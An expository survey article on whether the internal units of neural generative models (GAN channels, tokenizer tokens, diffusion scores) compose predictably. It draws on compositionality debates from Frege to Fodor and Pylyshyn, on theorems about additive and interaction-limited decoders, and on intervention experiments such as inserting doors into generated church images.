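# Do the internal units of neural generative models compose predictably?

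## What it means for internal units to compose

A system is compositional if the whole depends in a regular way on its parts. Philosophers and linguists developed the idea for language, and researchers now also apply it to generative neural networks, which produce images, audio or text. Such a network computes many intermediate results before its output, and a researcher can pause it partway, change some of those results and let it continue. An internal unit is any part of the intermediate results that a researcher can separately copy, remove or replace. Units compose predictably if the output for a new combination follows from what each unit does in other contexts and one fixed rule for combining them.

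In a network that generates pictures of churches, some units are active wherever it draws a door. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) switched these units on at chosen spots in new pictures. The new door matched the building around it, and no door appeared in the sky. The units fail a test of predictable composition if they have to add the same door everywhere, but they might pass if the test allows a rule such as "a door in the style of the wall, and nothing where there is no wall". Somebody would have to state that rule in advance, and it would have to hold for buildings nobody has tried yet.

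### The generators and their units

The church network is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 design in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns a short list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. A discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Bau and colleagues split the generator into two steps, r = h(z) and x = f(r). The early layers h turn the latent code z into a feature map r, and the later layers f turn r into the image x. A feature map is a stack of grids, usually coarser than the image, with one number at each grid position. Each grid is a channel, and Bau and colleagues count each channel as a unit. The later layers f are the decoder, the part of a generative model that turns internal units into output.

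What a unit represents depends on its layer. In a generator of living-room images with 14 convolutional layers, almost no channels in the first layer matched a kind of object. Many channels in layers 4 to 7 did, while channels from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. Even in the middle layers, an object tends to depend on several channels, and the door experiment switched on twenty together. Researchers therefore choose what counts as a unit when they pick a layer and a group of channels, and a different choice could lead to a different conclusion about the same network.

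Many newer image generators work in two stages. The first uses a tokenizer, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the image into a small set of vectors, called tokens, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. In the second stage, another network learns to produce new sets of tokens for the decoder. Some tokenizers keep the vectors continuous, while others replace each vector with an entry from a learned list, called the codebook. Using a codebook suits models that predict one item at a time but, according to *Accelerating Diffusion Decoders via Multi-Scale Sampling and One-Step Distillation* (2026), limits what the tokens can express. *MixTok* (2026) also distinguishes tokens in a two-dimensional grid, which each correspond to a place in the image, from tokens in a one-dimensional sequence, which do not. A token's position in a grid lets one guess where replacing it will change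 the image, but for a token in a sequence this has to be found by experiment.

In *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) explicitly ask that tokens compose. Swapping some of an image's tokens for those of another image should "yield predictable changes", and the result should still look like a natural image. These two requirements can conflict. A decoder could turn any mixture of tokens into a realistic picture by overriding whichever token does not fit, which would make the effect of a swap less predictable. The missing door in the sky may be an example.

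A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in steps. In training, the network receives an image with added noise and learns to estimate that noise. Up to a scaling factor, this estimate is the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies its estimate repeatedly, usually guided by text, a class label or a set of tokens. Latent diffusion does the same with a tokenizer's compressed vectors in place of pixels. The units can be the guiding tokens, the activations inside the network, or the scores for separate conditions, which can be added together. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a unit's influence mixes repeatedly with that of its neighbours, which complicates any experiment. The same tokens also give different images from different starting noise, so a fair comparison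 has to hold the noise fixed or average over it.

Autoregressive language models write a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all of them are transformers, whose workings Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, explain for readers outside the field. At every layer the model holds one activation vector for each position in the text, and this vector, or a direction within it, is the usual internal unit. Positions exchange information through attention:

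Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each position has a query vector (a row of Q), a key vector (a row of K) and a value vector (a row of V), and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The better a position's query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value that position receives. The softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to one, so adding a token that the query can attend to takes a little weight from every other token. Attention therefore has a small built-in context effect, which is a change in what a unit contributes that depends on the units around it.

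### From sentences to a prediction rule

Rudolf Carnap was the first to state the principle of compositionality explicitly, and he named it after his teacher Gottlob Frege. In its usual form, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. In symbols:

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

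Here F is a rule of grammar that joins the expressions e₁ to eₖ, m gives the meaning of an expression, and G combines meanings. When F joins "Caesar" with "conquered Gaul", G returns "true" if the person named belongs to the set of people who conquered Gaul, and "false" otherwise. If "Cicero" replaces "Caesar", the same G returns "false", although nobody has supplied a meaning for the new sentence as a whole. The principle also applies outside language, as in road signs, where a red circle with a diagonal bar contributes much the same meaning over a bent arrow as over a picture of a truck.

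Let a and b be two internal units of a network, let F(a, b) denote placing both in the same internal state, and let m(x) be the change x causes in the output. Units compose predictably if m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)), with the same G for every pair. The simplest G is addition. Pictures often require a different G, such as one in which the nearer object hides the farther one.

A unit's effect is always measured with the rest of the network in some particular state. Bau and colleagues measure the effect of a group of channels by forcing the group on and then off, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing the two images. They then average over many images and locations. This average is useful for finding door units, but it can be well above zero even for a unit that adds a door to any wall and never to the sky. The prediction rule therefore requires knowing how m(a) varies, as well as its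 mean.

The principle is also empty if G and m can be anything. *Compositionality* (Nefdt and Potts, 2024) reports a formal result that, under the standard definition, any semantics can be recast as a compositional one. The same can be done for a network by defining "what a does" as the complete list of a's effects alongside every possible set of other units, and letting G look up the right entry. The equation then holds but predicts nothing. The test has content only if one measures each unit in a limited number of settings, fixes G, and then checks the prediction on a combination used in neither step.

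### The challenge of 1988

In 1988, Fodor, a philosopher, and Pylyshyn, a psychologist, used the principle to argue against neural networks. Their paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compares two machines that both infer A from A&B. The "classical" machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. Its "A&B" contains an "A". The "connectionist" machine, a neural network, has separate nodes labeled "A&B" and "A". Activity spreads from the first to the second, but neither node is part of the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that this difference matters because thought and language are systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from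 a phrase book might be able to say only one of these, since any part of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. This gap cannot arise if the two thoughts consist of the same parts and each part makes about the same contribution to both, but nothing rules it out in a network of separate nodes. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, although a network might serve as the hardware on which a classical machine runs.

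Critics used that last concession against the argument. As Russin and colleagues recount, the philosopher David Chalmers objected that the argument rests on basic features of neural networks. A network that implements a classical machine also has these features, so the argument would rule out systematicity in that network too, which nobody believes.

Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for some influence of context, and their examples are useful for thinking about networks. "Kicked the bucket", in the sense of "died", is a real exception to compositionality, because knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is not much help in understanding it. The contribution of "good" also varies with its neighbour, since a good book is good to read and a good rest leaves one refreshed. But it varies by a rule (good things answer to our interest in things of that kind), which one can apply to a "good flurg" without knowing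 what a flurg is. When a door takes on the style of its building, the network may be following a rule, as with "good", or it may have in effect memorised which doors go with which buildings, as with the idiom. Five well-matched doors are not enough to show which. Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, went further than Fodor and Pylyshyn and accepted constituents that themselves differ from one context to another.

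The reply most directly relevant to generators is van Gelder's *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), which distinguishes two ways of building a whole from parts. In concatenative compositionality, the parts are literally present in the whole, as "P" is present in "P&Q". In functional compositionality, the parts need not be present, as long as there are general and reliable procedures for making the whole from the parts and for recovering the parts from the whole.

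His example uses Gödel numbers, which encode each formula of logic as a single number. Suppose the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the letter P has the number 5. The formula "not P" then becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. The numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5, but factorising it recovers both. Now suppose the letter Q has the number 7. No digit of 1944 stands for P, so we can't turn "not P" into "not Q" by replacing digits. Instead, we multiply by 9, which gives 2³ × 3⁷ = 17,496. Multiplying by 9 turns P into Q in the second place of any formula, but in the third place, where the base is 5, we would have to multiply by 25.

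A failed swap in a network experiment therefore does not prove that the network lacks composable parts. Exchanging channels or tokens tests for parts that sit in the state as separate pieces. If the result is a mess, the network may still hold the parts in a form that needs a different operation, such as adding a vector to the whole state. Conversely, a sequence of tokens has separate pieces by construction, but Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that a piece is a constituent only if it has a meaning of its own. Tokens that have meaning only all together would not be constituents.

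### Right outputs, parts and movable parts

Claims that a model "is compositional" can mean different things, and often they concern only its outputs. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) describes the standard test of systematicity, in which a model that has learned "red" and "car" separately should be able to handle "red car". It distinguishes systematicity from productivity, the ability to handle sequences longer than those in training. Tests of both properties measure behaviour and don't establish what happens inside the model.

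Russin and colleagues illustrate the gap with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates form a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty meanings and a rule for joining them, while another has learned all hundred sentences by heart. Because both speakers use these sentences identically, Evans proposed introducing a new name, z, in a single sentence, Fz, and testing whether the speaker then understands Gz and Hz. Tests on held-out combinations, which are combinations of familiar parts that the experimenter keeps out of training, follow the same logic. Success on such a test is hard to explain by memorisation, but it does not locate any parts inside the model. Nefdt and Potts use the term outcome compositionality for behaviour that merely looks compositional, and process compositionality for cases where the system actually carries out the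 corresponding steps.

To find out whether the internal state has parts, one can look for a channel that is active wherever there is a table, or train a second network to predict a property from the activations. Success shows that the activations contain the information in some accessible form, but not that the decoder uses it. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit that correlates with an object may not cause that object to appear.

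A third question is whether moving a part also moves its effect, which only intervention can answer. Evidence on any one of these questions is at best weak evidence on the other two. A generator could correctly draw a red car, having seen none in training, and still contain no part that makes a boat red when copied from the car to the boat. A network could also have a working door unit and still draw badly wherever a door adjoins something it never adjoined in training, because the decoder was not trained on that combination.

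### What a label is worth

Interpretability research tries to describe in human terms what the parts of a network do, often by giving them labels such as "sofa" or "fireplace". Bau and colleagues checked such labels for the 512 channels of one layer in a network that generates images of living rooms. They showed people the image patches that most activated each channel, and for 201 channels at least half of the answers agreed on a word. An automatic method confidently labeled 154 of these channels, and 104 of its labels matched the word people chose. Most of the mismatches were slight, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". In one larger mismatch, both labels fitted the images they were based on, but people labeled the channel "sofa" after viewing its top twenty images, while the automatic method labeled it "ceiling" using a sample of a thousand.

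A label summarises what a unit did alongside the other units that were active when somebody observed it. Anyone who wants to edit a picture with the unit, or predict how the network will handle an unusual input, needs the label to hold in other combinations too. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that the labels on a network's nodes play no role in how the network runs, so writing "door" on a channel does not make it behave like the word "door" in a sentence. If the units compose by a known rule, someone with 512 labels and that rule can predict much of what combinations of units do. Otherwise, each combination needs its own experiment, and 512 channels form 130,816 pairs, without counting larger groups or differences in where each unit is active in the picture.

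## What theory says about when parts can be recombined

Infinitely many functions agree on the pairs of internal units that a generator was trained on but differ on other pairs. Predicting the output for a new pair therefore requires an assumption about how units combine, and theorists have proved that several such assumptions are sufficient. Most of their results share one setup. A latent code z consists of blocks z₁, …, z_K, one per object or attribute, and a true process f turns the code into an image, x = f(z). The training images come from a set S of codes. The Cartesian-product extension of S contains every code that combines block values found somewhere in S. The theorems give conditions under which a learned decoder f̂ that agrees with f on S must also agree with it on the extension.

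### Outputs that are sums

Addition is the simplest rule of combination. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, call a decoder additive if it has one function per block and adds up their outputs:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + … + f_K(z_K)

Each f_k returns a whole image, and the sum runs pixel by pixel. With two blocks, any four codes that form a rectangle then satisfy

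f(a′, b′) = f(a′, b) + f(a, b′) − f(a, b)

If a pixel has brightness 2 at (a, b), 5 at (a′, b) and 3 at (a, b′), it must have brightness 6 at (a′, b′), even if nobody has ever seen that pair.

The same reasoning works for a learned decoder. Suppose f̂ is additive too and agrees with f on S. Then for every pair (a, b) in S,

f̂₁(a) − f₁(a) = f₂(b) − f̂₂(b)

The left side does not depend on b and the right side does not depend on a, so both sides keep the same value, c, as we move through S by changing one block at a time. The learned f̂₁ is too high by c and f̂₂ is too low by c, so the errors cancel in every sum, including the sums for unseen pairs. This requires that such moves within S can link any two of its pairs. If the training codes formed two groups with no value of a or b in common, each group could have its own c, and the errors would then not cancel for a pair that took a from one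 group and b from the other.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove a harder result, in which the learner isn't given the codes and must find them from the images alone. They assume that f is smooth and invertible, that each block's function gives different outputs for different values, that S is connected, and that the learned decoder reconstructs the training images exactly. They also need f to be "sufficiently nonlinear". If f were linear, a learner could replace z with almost any mixture of its entries and undo the mixing in the decoder. The decoder would still be additive and reconstruct every image, but each learned block would mix information about every object. Under all these assumptions, each learned block matches one true block, apart from the order of the blocks and the coordinates used inside them, and the cancellation argument applies to the whole extension.

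Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on images of two balls at varying heights, leaving out every image with both balls in the upper half. An additive and a non-additive decoder both reconstructed the training images with little error, but only the additive one could draw both balls high up. On the unseen images, a score for how well the learned codes tracked the true heights averaged 89.5 out of 100 for the additive decoder and 73.7 for the non-additive one. They conclude that a disentangled representation, in which separate units carry separate factors, is not enough for recombination, because a decoder can keep the factors separate everywhere in S and still produce arbitrary images outside it.

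However, few pictures are sums of their parts. Where one ball covers another, its colour replaces the other ball's colour instead of adding to it, and Lachapelle and colleagues had to discard images with such overlaps for some of their experiments. Some other rules can be reduced to addition. For example, if lighting multiplies the shade of a surface, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

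### Allowing parts to interact

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow many other rules, provided the learner knows the rule in advance:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Each component function φ_k turns one block into an intermediate image, and the composition function C merges these images. C corresponds to G in the prediction rule. In the main example, φ₁ and φ₂ each draw a coloured shape, called a sprite, and C lays the first over the second. The learner also has the true code of every training image and only has to learn the component functions.

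The training codes must meet two conditions. Every value of each block has to occur somewhere in S, though not in every combination. And for each value of block k, S must contain a finite set P′ of codes with that value such that

rank Σ_{p ∈ P′} ∂C/∂φ_k (φ(p)) = M

where M is the number of entries in the intermediate image. The derivative records how the final image responds to a change in the k-th intermediate image, and it is zero wherever another sprite covers that one. In the sprite example, then, the condition means that every pixel of the rear sprite shows in at least one training image. If the two sprites always sit in nearly the same place, part of the rear one never shows, and no learner could know what it looks like.

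The proof uses the chain rule, ∂f/∂z_k = (∂C/∂φ_k)(∂φ_k/∂z_k). The training data determine the left side. With enough examples, one can solve for ∂φ_k/∂z_k, the rate at which each component changes with its block. Integrating this rate from one code where the components are known gives φ_k for every value of its block, and applying C to the components then gives the output for every combination of blocks.

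In Wiedemer and colleagues' experiment, at least one of the two sprites was always in one of a few fixed configurations during training. A network with C built in explained 95.1% of the variance over the full range of combinations. An ordinary network fitted the training combinations almost as well, but over the full range its R² was −0.5, which is worse than always predicting the average image. When they instead kept the sprites so close together that parts of the rear one stayed hidden, building in C was no longer enough, and R² fell to 0.589. A version with transparent sprites generalised well even though it breaks the rank condition, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

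The theorem assumes that C is known, which is a large assumption. As with G, the rule constrains nothing if C can be any function, so the theorem is informative only when C is simple, like laying one picture over another, and the component functions do most of the computation.

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, require neither C nor the codes, and instead limit how intricately the blocks interact. Two latent variables z_i and z_j have no interaction if, at any given code, they affect different pixels. They have at most first-order interaction if ∂²f/∂z_i∂z_j = 0, so that both may change the same pixel but neither alters the other's effect on it. This is additivity again. In general, interaction is of order n at most if all cross derivatives of order n + 1 vanish, and a function whose blocks interact only that much has the form

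f(z) = Σ_k f_k(z_k) + Σ_{|α| ≤ n} c_α z^α

The second sum contains products of variables from different blocks, up to degree n. With two blocks of one number each and n = 2, the only such product is c·z₁z₂, and the rectangle from before leaves a remainder:

f(a′, b′) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a, b) = c(a′ − a)(b′ − b)

Suppose a fully observed rectangle with sides 1 and 1 has a remainder of 3. Then c = 3, and a rectangle with sides 2 and 4 must have a remainder of 3 × 2 × 4 = 24. The effect of z₁ depends on z₂, so there is a context effect, but it follows a rule that one can measure in a small part of S and apply everywhere else. Brady and colleagues prove this for n up to 2 and expect it to hold for higher orders.

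To find the blocks in the first place, they rely on the asymmetry in the title. A car can move without changing the street, but its front half cannot move without its back half. They assume that different blocks have at most nth-order interaction, and that no block splits into two pieces whose interaction is that simple. Now take a learned decoder that also allows at most nth-order interaction between blocks. It cannot put half the car in one block and half in another, because it could not then reproduce the way the halves depend on each other. (The theorem also needs technical conditions on S and on the derivatives of f.)

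This is looser than addition, and Brady and colleagues intend it to cover cases such as the reflection of a cylinder on a nearby cube. It still fits gradual effects better than sudden ones. At the edge of an opaque object, a pixel jumps from one colour to another, which a polynomial of degree two cannot reproduce. Recombination also requires the learned decoder to respect the limit on interaction even outside S, but their training method penalises interaction only on training images. Their experiments test whether the model separates objects, and do not test new combinations.

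The requirements on the training data can also be relaxed. In the causal model of *Learning by Analogy* (2025), discrete concepts determine the ranges of continuous latent variables, which can influence one another. Concepts can be recombined in a new way if, for every latent variable, some training combination covered the values that the variable's direct causes take in the new combination. This training combination can differ from one variable to another. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses a similar definition for reasoning in language models and gives conditions under which training recovers the hidden modules well enough for a model to handle combinations outside its training data.

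### Diffusion models as mosaics of patches

A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would have nothing to recombine. With finitely many training images y, the exact score at noise level t is

s_t(x) = (1/(1 − ᾱ_t)) Σ_y (√ᾱ_t · y − x) W_t(y | x)

where ᾱ_t falls from 1 to 0 as noise increases, and W_t(y | x) is the probability that the noisy image x started out as y. Every training image pulls x towards a dimmed copy of itself, with a strength that depends on W. As x approaches one of them, that image's W rises and its pull gets stronger, until x ends up as an exact copy.

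Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute new images to two restrictions on convolutional networks, which process an image by applying the same small filters at every position. The first is locality, which means that the score at a pixel depends only on a patch around it. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network has no information about where in the image a patch lies. (In practice, the padding at the edges of the image provides some position information.) Kamb and Ganguli derive the best possible score under these restrictions. It has the same form as the exact score, except that W compares the patch around each pixel with patches from anywhere in any training image. Distant pixels can therefore match different training images. If the process converges,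 each pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch most similar to the patch around it. They call such an image a locally consistent patch mosaic.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The exact score can produce only those two images, but the local score can produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide are possible, because the patch around a black pixel at the edge of a stripe has six black pixels out of nine. Stripes one pixel wide are impossible because that count falls to three. A large black square with sharp corners is also impossible, because the patch around a corner pixel has only four black pixels. The number of possible images grows exponentially with image size, but the patches do not combine freely, because each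 has to agree with its neighbours, which limits what can appear at a boundary.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the account on convolutional networks trained on four datasets of small images. They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise, and set the patch size at each noise level to fit the network. For the best-matching architecture on each dataset, the median r² between predicted and actual images was about 0.94 to 0.96. The formula also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. These occur because the patches are less than about five pixels wide late in the process, so distant parts of the image turn into limbs without information about how many limbs there already are. The formula predicted the images of a network with attention, which connects distant pixels directly, with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only copies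 training images. Attention often seemed to turn the mosaic into a coherent object.

Other researchers have found more evidence for locality but disagree about where it comes from. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* combines many local denoisers to produce images that resemble those of trained networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes from the statistics of the training images, not the network's design. If they are right, predicting which regions a network will treat separately requires knowing its training images as well as its architecture.

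### Conditions that control separate regions

Patch mosaics explain how a model can produce new images, but not how it responds to a new combination of instructions. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, extends the idea to conditions such as "an object at this location". Let J be the set of active conditions, and c_J their values. A model has a local conditional score if its score at pixel i is

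s_t[x | c_J](i) = ∇ log p_t[x_{N_i} | c_{L_i(J)}](i)

where N_i is some subset of the pixels and L_i(J) some subset of the active conditions. The score at a pixel may thus ignore most of the image and most of the instructions. Despite the name, the pixels in N_i need not be close to i.

Bradley's second definition concerns the distribution of images and not the score. A distribution is a conditional projective composition if each condition j controls its own region M_j, no two regions overlap, and

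p(x | c_J) = p(x_rest | ∅) · Π_{j ∈ J} p(x_{M_j} | c_j)

Here x_rest is the set of pixels that no active condition controls, and ∅ means no conditions. By Lemma 1, a distribution is a conditional projective composition with regions M_j exactly when its score is a local conditional score in which the score at a pixel in M_j depends only on the pixels in M_j and, if condition j is active, on that condition.

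Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per region. The score at pixel i is the derivative of this sum with respect to x_i, so every term that does not contain x_i drops out. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel independently, so the regions remain independent and the argument holds at every noise level. Conversely, if the score at each pixel i does not depend on any pixel k in another region, then ∂² log p/∂x_i∂x_k = 0 for all such pairs. This is the same additivity condition as before, now applied to the log-probability, so log p splits into a sum over regions and p into a product.

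The lemma has a small gap. Its proof treats regions without an active condition as independent of one another and of the background, but the product formula allows them to depend on each other. The lemma therefore requires this independence as an additional assumption.

An image with two independent pixels, each its own region, illustrates the lemma. Under condition c₁, the left pixel follows a normal distribution with mean 4. Under c₂, the right pixel follows one with mean 2. Both have variance 1. The score of a normal distribution is the mean minus the current value, divided by the variance, so for the image (1, 5) the scores are 4 − 1 = 3 on the left and 2 − 5 = −3 on the right. Changing the right pixel from 5 to 0 changes the right score to 2 but leaves the left score at 3. The left score also stays at 3 if a different condition moves the right pixel's mean to 5. A model trained on c₁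 and c₂ only in separate images therefore already has both scores it needs for an image with both conditions.

Now let the pixels have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because an object on one side reflects light onto the other. The left score becomes

[(4 − x₁) − 0.5 · (2 − x₂)] / 0.75

The left score is 6 at (1, 5) and about 2.7 at (1, 0). If the right pixel's mean moves to 5, the left score at (1, 5) becomes 4. The left score now depends on the right pixel and on the other condition, so images with only one of the conditions no longer supply the correct score for both together.

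### Nearly independent regions and hidden features

Noise makes this kind of dependence less important. Adding noise of variance 9 to both correlated pixels raises each one's variance to 10 and lowers their correlation to 0.05. The left pixel's score is then about 0.316 at (1, 5) and 0.291 at (1, 0). Ignoring the right pixel would give a score of 0.3 at both points, which is off by only a few per cent. Without the noise, the same approximation would give 3 at both points, while the true values are 6 and 2.7.

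Bradley proves a general version. For each region, the proof compares the region's distribution given everything else with its distribution given only its own condition, and takes the worst-case Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) over the rest of the image. If these worst cases are finite, their sum bounds the divergence between the true distribution and the one that the local conditional score produces, and they shrink as noise increases. Bradley suggests that a model could therefore settle the number and position of objects early, at high noise, when treating the conditions separately causes little error, and add shadows and other details later, when nearby pixels matter more than the conditions. This is plausible, but the proof does not establish it. At the highest noise, everything is nearly independent because almost nothing of the image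 is left, so the explanation works only if there is an intermediate noise level at which the conditions still shape the image and the regions are already almost independent.

Requiring disjoint regions excludes many cases. A shadow falls in another object's region, an object in front hides part of the one behind, and a style such as watercolour affects every pixel. For these cases, Bradley uses features instead of pixels. Suppose an invertible map A turns an image x into features z = A(x), and the features split into separate groups for "watercolour", "cat" and "sushi". Lemma 1 then applies to the features, so the score of a style feature depends only on other style features and the style condition.

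However, diffusion adds noise to pixels, not to features. If lighting multiplies surface shade, the logarithm of a clean pixel is a sum of two terms, but the logarithm of a noisy pixel is not. The network would need a different map for each noise level, and each map would depend on the unknown distribution of images. Bradley considers it unclear how feasible this is. If the features do split, the average changes in score caused by any two conditions must be orthogonal, because they involve different features. This is easier to check, and Bradley finds partial evidence of it inside the text-to-image model SDXL, though orthogonal changes can also occur without a full split. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) also derives orthogonality for models that recognise images. It relies on idealised requirements, one of which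 is that retraining on any other valid set of combinations should leave the model's predictions unchanged.

### Whether training finds the structure

The guarantees so far apply either to decoders that already have the right form or to the true distribution of images. Most generators don't have that form built in. A network trained on scenes with up to three objects can fit them in many ways, and Lemma 1 does not imply that training will find the one that extends to six. In Bradley's experiments on synthetic scenes, the way the network received the object locations, with nothing else changed, determined whether it could handle extra objects.

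A decoder can also handle unseen combinations without the form that theory prescribes. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) compares a decoder that limits interaction between blocks with a more flexible one. On unseen combinations, the restricted decoder reached 83.4% accuracy and the flexible one 78.5%, while encoder-only networks scored close to zero. The paper suggests that optimisation itself may have imposed the missing restriction on the flexible decoder.

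Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study directly what training finds, using kernel models. These keep their internal representation fixed and learn only a final weighted sum, which makes them simple enough to analyse and a fair approximation to some neural networks. In the inputs they consider, the similarity of two examples depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that a trained model of this kind assigns a value to each component and to each group of components it has seen together, and adds these values up. For a new pair it has no value for the pair as a whole, so its output is

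f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

The model is therefore additive on new pairs, although nobody designed it to be, so it cannot do some tasks. Suppose it must decide whether two items belong to the same class. A and D belong to different classes, and the model has not seen the pairs (A, A), (D, D), (A, D) and (D, A). The first two pairs should score high and the last two low, but by the rectangle rule, the first two scores must add up to the same total as the last two.

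Even a task that really is additive can go wrong, through what Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorization leak. In one task the model has to add two hidden numbers. During training it can attribute part of each answer to the specific pair, and this part is missing when the pair is new. For a family of such tasks they derive that the model outputs m times the correct sum, with

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

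S measures how strongly the representation encodes individual components, and it reaches its maximum of ½ when nothing in the representation is specific to a pair. The training set contains every pair with at least one component from a chosen group of size p. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is ⅔, so the model outputs 4 when the correct sum is 6. With p = 3, it outputs about 5.1. More varied training data reduce the error, which disappears at S = ½.

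Models can also fail by relying on shortcuts. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features matters. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Many of the kernel models relied on it, and those models got every new combination wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on image versions of both tasks. These also gave compressed sums for new pairs, and they scored below chance on the hardest version of the context task.

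## Inserting, copying and tiling parts of image feature maps

The most direct way to test whether a trained generator meets the conditions for predictable recombination is to change part of its internal state and look at the image it produces. The oldest experiments of this kind force chosen channels on or off at chosen positions of a feature map. Related experiments combine whole regions from different images or place them side by side. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used GANs. Most current image generators are diffusion models with a different architecture, so the older results may not apply to them.

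### Finding the channels behind a door

Bau and colleagues used Progressive GANs, each of which generates one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms. For the door experiment, they used the fourth layer of the church generator, which has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. Each grid position corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel block of the final image.

They began by looking for channels whose activity coincides with a kind of object. They enlarged each channel's grid to the size of the image and marked the pixels where the channel exceeded a threshold. A segmentation model, which is a separate network that labels every pixel with the kind of object it shows, marked the area of each object in the same image. The match between the two areas is their intersection over union:

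IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in either area)

If a channel marks 40 pixels, a table covers 60, and 25 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 25/75, or about 0.33. One channel in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34 across a thousand images, even though the tables differed in colour, material and shape. Bau and colleagues also accepted much looser matches, with a cut-off of 0.05.

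To test whether such channels also produce the object, they forced a group of channels U off and on. Off means zero, and on means that each channel takes a constant value k, its average activation at places where the object is present. The average causal effect of U on an object class c is

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

where x_i is the image with the channels on, x_a is the image with them off, and s_c is 1 for a pixel that the segmentation model assigns to c and 0 otherwise. E is the average over latent codes and positions. Suppose doors fill 5% of the tested pixels with the channels on and 1% with them off. The difference is 4 percentage points. Bau and colleagues then divide by how common the object is, so that rare and common objects are comparable. If doors normally fill 2% of pixels, the final figure is 2.

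Bau and colleagues wanted the twenty channels with the largest effect, but there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose twenty channels out of 512, too many to try. So they gave each channel a weight α between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the intervention applies to it. With α = 0.3, switching "on" replaces the channel's value r by 0.3k + 0.7r, and switching "off" replaces it by 0.7r. Since the output changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can adjust all 512 of them at once to increase δ, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. They took the starting weights from the IoU scores and, after the optimization, kept the twenty channels with the largest weights.

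Most positions in a church image provide no information about doors, so the search used only positions that already had a door and, in equal number, positions that had none but gained one when all 512 channels were set to k. The need for this filter suggests that at some positions even replacing every channel produces no door. If so, the state of the neighbouring positions, and not only the other 492 channels at the same position, helps prevent a door from appearing in the sky.

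### Inserting doors and removing furniture

Bau and colleagues then switched on the twenty door channels at single positions in new church images. In five different buildings, the same intervention produced doors that matched the building in size, alignment and colour. Where there was already a door, the intervention sometimes only made it larger. The effect was strongest where the image had a window or bricks. At most positions, including all those in the sky or on trees, no door appeared.

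They also followed the inserted signal through the later layers. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14 it was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky, so the later layers respond differently to the same insertion depending on its location. How these layers suppress the signal in the sky remained an open question.

Removing objects also gave mixed results. In conference rooms, switching off twenty channels per object class removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs rarely disappeared and instead became smaller and sparser. In bedrooms, windows were about as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when it is a defining part of the scene, since a conference room nearly always has chairs and a bedroom nearly always has a window.

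A simpler possibility is that removing twenty channels was not enough. In one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 channels matched tables or parts of tables, and in a living-room generator 65 matched sofas. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), examined a channel that matched parts of windows in kitchens and found many images with large windows in which it was inactive, so other channels can evidently draw windows too. Some tables may therefore survive the removal of twenty channels because the remaining table channels still draw them, not because of any rule about conference rooms.

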